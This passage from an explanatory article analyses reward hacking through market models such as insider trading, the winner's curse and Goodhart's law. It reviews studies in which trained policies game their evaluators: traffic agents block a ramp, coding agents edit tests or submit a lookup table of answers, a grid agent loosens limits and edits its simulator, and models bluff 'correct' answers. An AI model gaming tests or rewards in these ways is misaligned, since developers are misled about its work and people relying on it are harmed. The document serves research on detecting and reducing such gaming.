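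Outputs usually share features, so a high score for one also raises the logits of similar ones. The theory has helped only modestly in practice. Shang and colleagues devised a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a mistake when all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

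Underrating an answer has the same effect as overrating every other answer by the same amount, because only differences between scores matter. If the base policy often gives a correct answer that the evaluator underrates, training shifts probability toward answers that are overrated by comparison.

### Exploitation without an informed party

Accepting the highest offer can lead to a loss even without adverse selection. In an auction, bidders may all make unbiased estimates of what an item is worth, but the winner is likely to be someone who guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. The same thing happens when one evaluator scores many outputs and the highest-scoring one is selected. If ten outputs all deserve a 5, and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 6.5. With 100 outputs, it will average about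 7.5. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) measures this effect as a "hacking gap", the average reward-model error on the selected output, and applies it to best-of-n sampling, which selects by score without access to gold reward.

Noise of this kind explains why proxy and gold reward separate, but it doesn't easily explain why gold reward falls. *Constructing Goodhart* observes that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing a nearly correct measure gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Gao and colleagues' result for bell-curve noise, that harder optimization still helps on average, holds under a wide range of assumptions.

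Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise just described. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument can record accurately. Output J in the table of ten is an example. In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. A coding model that edits the tests instead of fixing the code does much the same. Only adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals.

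Reinforcement learning most closely resembles the cobra effect, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for a version of adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders had no prior quarrel with the authorities and wanted dead cobras because of the bounty. Similarly, a policy tends to produce high-scoring outputs because of its training.

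*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that plan using a mistaken model of their environment. If a change to a policy improves its performance according to the mistaken model but worsens it according to the true one, a step in that direction is enough to produce exploitation, even if nobody knows that the models disagree.

Selection by score is therefore enough to explain the overoptimization curves for best-of-n, so adverse selection is useful only if it explains something else. The two explanations make different predictions about outputs from the base policy and the trained policy that have the same prompt and the same score. If selection by score were the only effect, the two groups would have the same average gold reward. If the policy were also choosing outputs because the evaluator overrates them, the trained policy's outputs would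 have a lower average. Such a gap would not prove that the policy is informed, because ordinary training also shifts probability between similar outputs, but the absence of a gap would be strong evidence against the comparison with informed traders.

### Hidden information or hidden action?

Economists distinguish between two problems that arise when one person relies on another who knows more. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) explains that a client faces adverse selection when they cannot observe an agent's ability, and moral hazard when they cannot observe what the agent does after accepting the job. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies both terms to AI, linking adverse selection to what people do not know about a model before they give it a task, and moral hazard to internal operations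 they cannot observe.

The case for treating the problem as hidden information rather than hidden action is that the evaluator often sees everything the policy does. When a model writes a proof, the text is the action, and the evaluator can read all of it but cannot see how good the proof is, like a dealer who can inspect a share certificate but not the company's prospects. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) goes further and attributes AI misalignment entirely to an information gap. It argues that human agents have desires of their own, but that developers could program the correct reward function into an AI if they could specify it. In the paper's game, though, the person knows the reward and the robot has to infer it, whereas in a market the trader has the information that the dealer needs.

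The case for hidden action is that a policy does not arrive with goods to sell. Its behavior develops in response to the scores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a classic model of moral hazard by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluator scores only some of them. Let w be how much a quality matters to the developer, r the weight the evaluator gives it, and a, between 0 and 1, how strongly evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The distortion index is

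D = a × (r/w) + (1 − a) for a scored quality

D = 1 − a for an unscored quality.

Suppose accuracy, pleasing the user and concision matter equally, a is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluator gives pleasing the user twice its true weight, gives accuracy 0.8 times its true weight, and ignores concision. The indices are then 1.5 for pleasing the user, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for concision, so the agent puts 68% of its effort into pleasing the user, 24% into accuracy and 8% into concision. Total quality is 8% lower than with the equal split the developer would want.

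Wang and Huang point out that developers can estimate r directly from a reward model, which employers cannot do with a human supervisor. Developers could then use the index to rank likely distortions before training. Because total effort is fixed, a scored quality with an index above 1 does not always get too much of it, contrary to their claim. With indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5 in the same example, the middle quality gets only 12%. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion is inevitable because they assume that evaluation always leaves something out. A single overall score that weighted every quality as the developer does would cause no distortion. The assumption is most plausible for agents that use many tools, since ten tools form 45 pairs that could interact badly and twenty form 190.

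The rent-seeking study provides some support for this account. Neither proxy rewarded correctness, and the share of factual questions answered correctly fell in all four combinations of policy and proxy. The share fell from 41% to 35% for Qwen policies trained against the Qwen proxy, and from 35% to 2% for Llama policies trained against the Llama proxy. Those Llama policies had almost stopped answering.

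Moral hazard seems to describe ordinary training better, since scores shape behavior and the policy may know nothing about the reward model's errors. Hidden information becomes more important when the choice between honest work and a hack depends on something the evaluator cannot see, such as whether the policy can solve the problem. In the example of the two coding problems, that dependence arose from the base policy's abilities alone. A model that used a hack only when it recognized that it was stuck would be much closer to an informed trader. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated.

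## How fast should exploitation grow with the policy's information advantage?

A trader's or policy's information advantage is how much its choices depend on errors in the price or score. Economic models predict how a trader's gains grow with this advantage, and a similar statistical result applies to picking the best-looking of many estimates. Applying either result to a policy and its evaluator is an extrapolation.

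### A fixed dealer and one who reprices

In the model of insider trading by Kyle, each share that traders buy raises the price by λ. Let g be the gap between what the asset is worth and the price before anyone trades. An insider who knows g and buys q shares expects to gain g − λq on each, or q(g − λq) in total. The best order is g/(2λ), which earns g²/(4λ). If the gap averages zero and has a standard deviation of s, the insider's average gain is

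fixed slope: s²/(4λ).

The market makers in the model do not leave λ fixed. They set it to s/(2n), where n is the standard deviation of the noise traders' order. Substituting this value gives

reset slope: sn/2.

Doubling s therefore quadruples the insider's profit if the dealer keeps the same slope, but only doubles it if the dealer adjusts the slope to the new s. In the table below, n is 1,000 shares and the fixed slope is $0.005, which is correct for s = $10.

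| s | Insider's average gain, fixed slope | Insider's average gain, reset slope |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $20 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $40 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Noise traders lose λn² on average. With the fixed slope, that is $5,000 in every row, so the dealer loses the remaining $75,000 when s is $40. With the reset slope, noise traders lose $20,000 at the same s, which covers the informed trader's whole gain, and the dealer breaks even.

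The same formulas cover an insider who knows only part of the gap, if s is the standard deviation of the insider's best estimate of it. Then s = ρe, where e is the standard deviation of the gap itself and ρ is the correlation between the gap and the estimate. An insider who knows nothing about the gap gains nothing, however badly the dealer has priced the asset. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, an insider whose estimate has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap can at most double s by learning more. Beyond that, s grows only if the dealer's pricing errors get larger.

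A frozen reward model doesn't lower its scores as the policy exploits it. A trader facing a dealer whose price never fell would keep selling without limit. In training, a KL penalty can limit exploitation. If scores are normally distributed, a penalty of fixed strength also makes exploitation grow with the square of the errors' standard deviation, so the quadratic prediction is fairly plausible for a frozen reward model.

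The linear prediction is much less certain for an evaluator that developers keep correcting. Honest outputs might hide a policy's hacks as noise traders hide an insider's orders, but noise traders' losses also fund the insider's profits, and training has no counterpart to those losses.

### What a fixed spread is worth

Suppose the dealer also adds $1 to the price for buyers and subtracts $1 for sellers, and never changes this half-spread. The insider now trades only when the gap is larger than $1, and earns (|g| − 1)²/(4λ). If the gap follows a bell curve, the insider keeps this fraction of the average gain without a spread:

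2[(1 + a²)Q(a) − aφ(a)], where a = 1/s.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Q(a) is the area under it beyond a. At s = 1, Q is 0.1587 and φ is 0.2420, so the fraction is 2(0.3174 − 0.2420), or 0.15. Setting λ to $0.25 keeps the other numbers simple:

| s | How often the insider trades | Average gain, no spread | Average gain with the spread | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
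| $0.50 | 5% | $0.25 | $0.003 | 99% |
| $1 | 32% | $1 | $0.15 | 85% |
| $2 | 62% | $4 | $1.68 | 58% |
| $4 | 80% | $16 | $10.55 | 34% |

Without a spread, each doubling of s quadruples the gain. With a spread, the first doubling in the table multiplies the gain by 52, the second by 11 and the third by 6. This kind of defense could therefore look almost perfect in tests with a weak policy but lose most of its effect against a stronger one. To keep the reduction at 85%, the half-spread would have to grow in proportion to s, so the dealer would need to know s.

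These figures depend on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the price is right in 35 cases out of 36 and wrong by $6 in the other. The standard deviation is again $1, but the spread now reduces the insider's gain by only 31%, because a $1 charge is small compared with a $6 mistake. The evaluator made this kind of mistake when it overrated output J in the table of ten by 6 points.

In training, the closest counterpart to a spread is a penalty that is larger for scores the evaluator is less sure of.

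### The price of a nat

An s of $1 can mean a small mistake that the insider knows exactly or a large one that the insider barely understands. Mutual information measures the insider's knowledge separately from the size of the mistake. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning how a fair coin landed, for example, reduces uncertainty by log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

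*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) defines a market maker's "information disadvantage" as the variance of the market maker's belief about the value divided by the variance of the noise in the trader's signal. If the belief and the noise are both normally distributed, a ratio of R means that the signal carries ½ log(1 + R) nats of information about the value. Raising R from 1 to 15 quadruples this information, from 0.35 to 1.39 nats, but raises s only from 71% to 97% of its ceiling.

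In one kind of market, a nat has a fixed price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed an automated dealer for prediction markets, where people bet on events. A sponsor who wants a good forecast covers its losses. In the simplest case, the dealer sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and after selling q of them it charges

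price = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b)).

The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many shares it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100, the price starts at $0.50, and the true probability of the event is 0.9. A trader who knows this probability buys 220 shares for a total of $161, which raises the price to $0.90. The trader makes $59 if the event happens and loses $161 if it does not, for an average profit of $36.80. This average equals b times the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the opening prices, which is 0.368 nats.

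A trader who moves the price only part of the way to the true probability earns only part of the available profit. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) shows that, for b = 1, the expected profit is the KL divergence of the truth from the old price minus its divergence from the new one, and derives similar results for other pricing rules. With b = 100 and a true probability of 90%, someone who moves the price from $0.50 to $0.70 earns $25.20 on average and leaves $11.60 for whoever moves it to $0.90. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the same quantity for the operator, whose average loss is b times the divergence of the closing prices from the opening prices if the closing prices are right. The post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that the expected profit from any signal is b times its mutual information with the outcome.

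Profit is thus exactly proportional to information in nats. Measured against the gap in the price, it looks much like Kyle's result for a fixed slope:

| True probability | Gap from the opening price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | $0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | $2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | $8.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | $36.80 |

Each doubling of the gap roughly quadruples the profit, up to a maximum of b log 2, or $69.30, for a trader who is certain. The limit applies to all traders together, however often they trade, because what the dealer pays out depends only on the first and last prices. A dealer who kept selling at $0.50 would lose an average of $0.40 per share, with no limit on the total loss, and a frozen evaluator is more like that dealer. Brahma and colleagues point out that reducing b to lower the dealer's losses makes the price jumpier. They also built a dealer that learns from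 trades. It usually lost less while trading as readily, but it has no guaranteed maximum loss.

### When the information runs out

A dealer without a sponsor can limit what informed traders take, if it learns. Touzo, Marsili and Zagier (2020), in *Information thermodynamics of financial markets*, studied the 0-or-1 asset from Glosten and Milgrom's model when the same asset keeps trading and the dealer revises the quotes after every trade. As before, a fraction v of traders know the value. Touzo and colleagues proved that informed traders' total gain, over unlimited time, averages no more than T × H. H is the entropy of the value, which measures how uncertain it was before trading began and equals log 2 for even odds. T depends only on v:

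T = 1 / [(1 + v)/2 × log((1 + v)/(1 − v))].

They call T the market's temperature, because the same inequality limits how much work an idealized engine can extract from knowing where a particle is. Their exact formula for the gain shows how close the limit is at even odds:

| Informed traders | T | Limit on total gain | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 | 6.28 | 6.24 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
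| 50% | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The gain falls as the share of informed traders rises, although each of them knows just as much. Their trades reveal the value sooner, so they have less time to profit from knowing it. The dealer breaks even throughout, so the informed traders' gain comes from noise traders' losses.

If the dealer instead left the quotes at 0.40 and 0.60, each informed trade would keep earning 0.40. With 20% of traders informed, seven such trades would earn slightly more than the learning dealer loses to informed traders in total, on average. This suggests that in training, how long a mistake stays uncorrected could matter more than how well the policy understands it.

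### Choosing the highest score

Profit is the error in a price multiplied by the quantity traded. Exploitation, as defined for reward models, is only an average error, so it should grow more slowly than profit as the policy's information advantage increases.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a result of this kind about data analysis. Suppose a researcher estimates many quantities and reports whichever estimate looks most interesting. Each estimate is right on average, and its errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average error in the reported estimate is then at most

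σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice of what to report and the estimates. A choice made in advance uses no information about the noise and has no bias. Picking the largest of m equally good estimates uses log m nats.

The same mathematics applies to best-of-n sampling, with outputs in place of quantities and scores in place of estimates. In the earlier example of ten outputs that all deserve a 5, the winner's average error was 1.5, and the limit is 2.1. With 100 outputs, the error was 2.5, and the limit is 3.0. The error gets proportionally closer to the limit as the number of outputs grows, so quadrupling the information eventually about doubles the exploitation.

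Russo and Zou's limit applies to random errors, which would come out differently with new data. A habit that all raters share, such as favoring long answers, would reappear every time. A policy could exploit that habit by always writing long answers, without any information about the noise in a particular evaluator's scores. The limit doesn't cover this kind of error unless the developer treats the habit itself as a random draw.

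How fast exploitation grows also depends on the tails of the error distribution. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) argues that heavy-tailed errors call for measures other than mutual information. The table below gives the average error on the top-scoring output when all outputs are equally good, for three error distributions with the same standard deviation. In the exponential case, the chance of an error larger than x eventually shrinks by the same factor for each extra unit of x, while in the power-law case it shrinks only in proportion to 1/x³.

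| Outputs | Information used (nats) | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

The three are hard to tell apart with ten outputs, but with a million, exploitation under the power law is more than 30 times as large as under the bell curve. Any forecast of how exploitation grows therefore depends mostly on assumptions about rare, large errors, which small tests are unlikely to find.

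Good information has a limit of the same form. Aouad and colleagues consider a developer with M comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats from the base policy. The gold rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any given response suits a prompt with probability p. They proved that no policy can improve the average gold reward by more than

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

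Once the comparisons are the limiting factor, making use of one more nat takes about 2.7 times as many of them.

Their experiments support this slow growth. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward, compared with 57% for M. Log M did nearly as well as its square root for that proxy, so the experiments are better evidence that returns diminish sharply than that the square root is exactly right.

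### Capability can cut both ways

None of these formulas includes the policy's skill at the task. The capability gap (how much better the policy is at the task than the evaluator is at judging it) could widen while the information advantage stayed the same. A more capable policy would be better at honest work, but it might also understand the evaluator's mistakes better, which would raise ρ, or reach outputs with larger errors, which would raise e.

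Having one output that is much better than the rest reduces the risk of selecting an overrated one. Suppose one of the ten outputs deserves an 8 instead of a 5, while the evaluator's errors stay the same. The good output then wins about 90% of the time, and the winner's average error falls from 1.5 to 0.35. Russo and Zou found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 estimates. As they raised the true value of one quantity from one to four standard deviations above the rest, the choice depended less on noise and the bias shrank.

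Honest ability also affects how often training produces hacks. The following table takes the hard coding problem from the earlier example, in which training kept the base policy's ratio of honest passes to hacks, and adds two invented successors to that base policy:

| Base policy | Honest passes in 100 attempts | Hacks in 100 attempts | Hacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 83% |
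| Better mainly at coding | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Better mainly at hacking | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Both successors are more capable than the original and find more hacks. Training produces fewer hacks only if honest passes have grown by a larger factor than hacks have. We can't tell from theory alone which grows faster, so training could produce either more hacks or fewer. If developers give a stronger policy harder problems, its rate of honest passes may be no higher than before.

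### The argument from very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a much more definite conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which is that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. In their model, an outcome can be the whole history of what happens after deployment. People's true preferences give each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent understands its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

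They compare the result with two reference points. The contemporary value is the best a policy can do on average without information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained controller typically falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best a fully capable agent can do on average if its reward function has nothing to do with what people want. They assume this is close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because most ways of rearranging the world would destroy things people value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

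Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Random changes to the code would probably do much less damage.

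The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D/A.

A is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability slightly above the primordial value. Roughly, D reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. Since that outcome will probably be unattainable, the designer needs a list of about 1/A safe outcomes.

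Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.01, and A is one in a million. Then D is 2.3 bits, and the proxy reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released. Collecting that many would be a lot of work, but hardly impossible. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might have millions or billions of entries. A reward model also learns about human preferences from the text used to pretrain its language model, and those bits count toward the total.

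The agent in this model knows the environment but nothing about where the proxy reward is wrong, so it is not an informed trader. The proof starts with a proxy reward that, like a dealer's break-even price, equals each outcome's expected true value given the information the proxy contains. The average error on the outcomes the agent chooses is therefore zero.

Exploitation can still be large, because it also depends on the average error under the base policy. A proxy that contains little information rates most outcomes near zero, including those that would follow if the agent did nothing useful. People value those outcomes much more highly, because the world already reflects much of what they want. The agent therefore gives up something the proxy badly underrates for something it rates correctly. The trading models above would not predict this loss from the trader's knowledge of pricing errors,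 because here the trader has none.

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. This removes the benefit of capability in the coding example, where a better policy could find more solutions of a kind the evaluator scored correctly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical values. The minimum then depends on the probability that the agent can reach a group, which may be much easier than reaching a single outcome. They argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, but their argument covers only deterministic environments in which similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances.

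The designer must also choose a fixed reward before the agent learns about its environment. They expect that updating the reward as the agent acts would work better, but leave open when this would be enough.

Limited optimization can be useful even in their model. They prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy reward and some degree of optimization beat the contemporary value on average. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, but it does not show how to find the right degree of optimization.

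A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), uses different reference points. It measures harm from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the severity of that harm by how far performance falls toward the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slight harm on this scale. Exploitation does not by itself imply harm, slight or severe. In the table of ten outputs, exploitation had reached 3.3 points at n = 8, when the selected outputs were still better than the base policy's.

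Whether making the policy more capable helps or hurts depends largely on how well the evaluator generalizes. If high scores still tend to indicate good work on outputs unlike any the evaluator was trained on, a more capable policy can earn them by doing good work. Otherwise, greater capability mainly gives the policy more ways to score well without doing what people want.

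## Do more capable policies exploit their evaluators more?

Exploitation grew with capability in some experiments, stayed the same in others, and shrank in the rest. Much depends on what the researchers varied. Some made the policy larger, some replaced the evaluator, and some compared finished models that differ in many ways, including how hard their developers tried to stop them from cheating.

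### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran some of the earliest systematic tests. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river shooting at enemies. For each, they wrote a gold reward and at least one flawed proxy, then used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

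| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Gold reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No drop |
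| COVID | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No drop |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | No drop |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not cost | Gradual drop |

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the policy controls a few of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer, because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

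Pan and colleagues also tried other ways of making a policy more capable. Longer training in Riverraid raised the gold reward at first and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it under the same kind of flaw in the proxy reward. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the gold reward. More COVID testing, which told the policy more about infections, also lowered it, but by less. In these last two cases, a developer watching only the proxy reward would have seen little or no change.

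In the Riverraid version that penalized shooting, greater skill helped policies earn both rewards. Larger networks flew better, survived longer, and collected points by passing checkpoints. The gold reward generally rose with network size, although some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start while the clock kept running.

Even the proxies that led to drops usually had a clear positive correlation with gold reward over 30 runs of the same policy, and the correlation remained fairly high after training had exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also built detectors to catch exploitation by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, approved policy, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one of five sets of policies.

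### Would a spread cause such jumps?

With the fixed spread in the previous section, the insider's gain grew steeply but continuously as the pricing errors got larger. An insider whose trade is barely worthwhile earns almost nothing from it, and the dealer loses only what the insider earns, so the dealer's losses rise from zero without a jump.

The policy's reward and the developer's loss are separate quantities, and this alone can cause a jump in the loss, even without a spread. Suppose merging earns proxy and gold rewards of 10 each. Blocking the ramp earns a gold reward of 2 and a proxy reward that rises from 8 to 12 as the policy gets more skillful. Once the proxy reward for blocking passes 10, training favors blocking, and the gold reward falls from 10 to 2 while the proxy reward barely changes. In the experiments, the proxy reward also rose quickly at the threshold, as it would if small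 networks could not learn the higher-reward behavior at all.

Each of these simulations has only one task, so a change of strategy shows up in the average. A language model trains on thousands of prompts and would probably change strategy at different times on different prompts. The averages to which Gao and colleagues fitted smooth curves could therefore include many sudden drops on individual prompts.

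### A weak judge or a larger policy

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that varied both the policy and the evaluator. The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

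Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They measured the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The total gap between the rewards also widened, because GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. The rising share therefore wasn't only a sign that the policy was running out of real improvements. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was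 still improving when training ended.

The researchers then repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues also found almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward for a larger policy as for a smaller one. Replacing the judge had an obvious effect, but a modest effect of policy size could have gone undetected, because both comparisons cover only about a fivefold range of sizes and the rubric experiments had one run per setting.

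The share of new credit given by mistake was no larger for more capable policies. This may be because the larger policies found more answers that deserved credit and more that received it wrongly, in about the same proportion.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed either. Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion in 36% of cases, credited something the answer never stated in 35%, and accepted content that was only loosely related in 29%. These proportions were similar for both judges and at every stage of training, which suggests that the policies got better at triggering a few common mistakes and did not discover new kinds.

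Tests before training understated the difference between the judges. On the base policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and 3.6 times as often in science. Over the training runs, it did so about seven times as often. Part of the increase may come from a stricter definition of a mistake during training, which required all three panel models to disagree with the judge. But training should also widen the difference, since it favors the answers a judge overrates.

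Policies could still exploit the stronger judge because the rubrics were flawed. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The panel models preferred the trained medical policy to the base policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base policy on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Training against the stronger judge still did less damage, lowering overall quality in medicine by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 points for the weaker judge.

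### Stronger coding agents leave smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on 30 programming projects, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query.

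Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but every model had some gap.

Much of this gap, which Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking, could be inability. A model that can write each feature but cannot make them work together will fail the hidden tests without trying to game anything. And when every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, so saying that stronger models have smaller gaps is almost the same as saying that they write better programs. But some cases were plainly gaming. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs and their answers.

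For the developer, though, a broken program that passes the tests is an evaluator error whatever the reason. By that standard, the result is good evidence that capability can reduce the average error, but weaker evidence about exploitation, which also depends on how large the error was before the agents started optimizing against the tests.

Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines. A stronger model on a harder project could therefore leave as large a gap as a weaker model on an easier one.

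More effort by the same model could not replace a better model. Without any retraining, the agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised the code, sometimes exploring several versions in parallel. Additional rounds did not remove the gap and often made the worst cases worse. Pan and colleagues counted longer training as a form of capability, but longer training or search also adds optimization pressure, which can increase exploitation by a policy that is no better at honest work.

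### When honest work pays better than a bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made skill at honest work the main variable. Suppose a model has to say whether a program works. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward of r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, because no test can confirm that answer. When a program has a bug that the tests miss, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b.

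Let p be the model's success rate, the share of its attempts that the checker accepts. An honest attempt on a buggy program then earns pr on average, so training should favor honesty when

pr/b > 1.

If an accepted attempt pays 1.25 times as much as a bluff, for example, the model needs a success rate above 80%.

The main experiments used logic puzzles as a simpler stand-in for programs. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The model could earn b by answering "yes", even without a valid proof. To earn r for answering "no", it had to list everything that did follow from the facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as how often the model answered "no" when that was the correct answer. They ran similar tests with real code, and with math problems on which the model could earn b by answering "I don't know".

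Across seven combinations of task and model, no run that began with pr/b above 1 ended in wholesale bluffing. One model's p rose from 0.66 to 0.77 after a round of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained both the original and the retrained version with r about 1.4 times b, which put pr/b at 0.92 for the original and 1.07 for the retrained version. In three runs of each, the original's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%, while the retrained version stayed at least 67% honest.

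The extra round of training also settled the model's answers on puzzles where "yes" was right, which separately reduced the incentive to bluff. A second comparison avoids this problem. Some runs rewarded honest answers by lottery, with a chance of winning equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start as with the checker, but it didn't rise as the model improved. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker drifted toward bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the model's attempts improved fast enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing.

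Developers cannot prevent bluffing just by increasing the reward for honest attempts. When pr/b was 3, two coding models recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, because they had extended the habit of answering "buggy" to bug-free programs.

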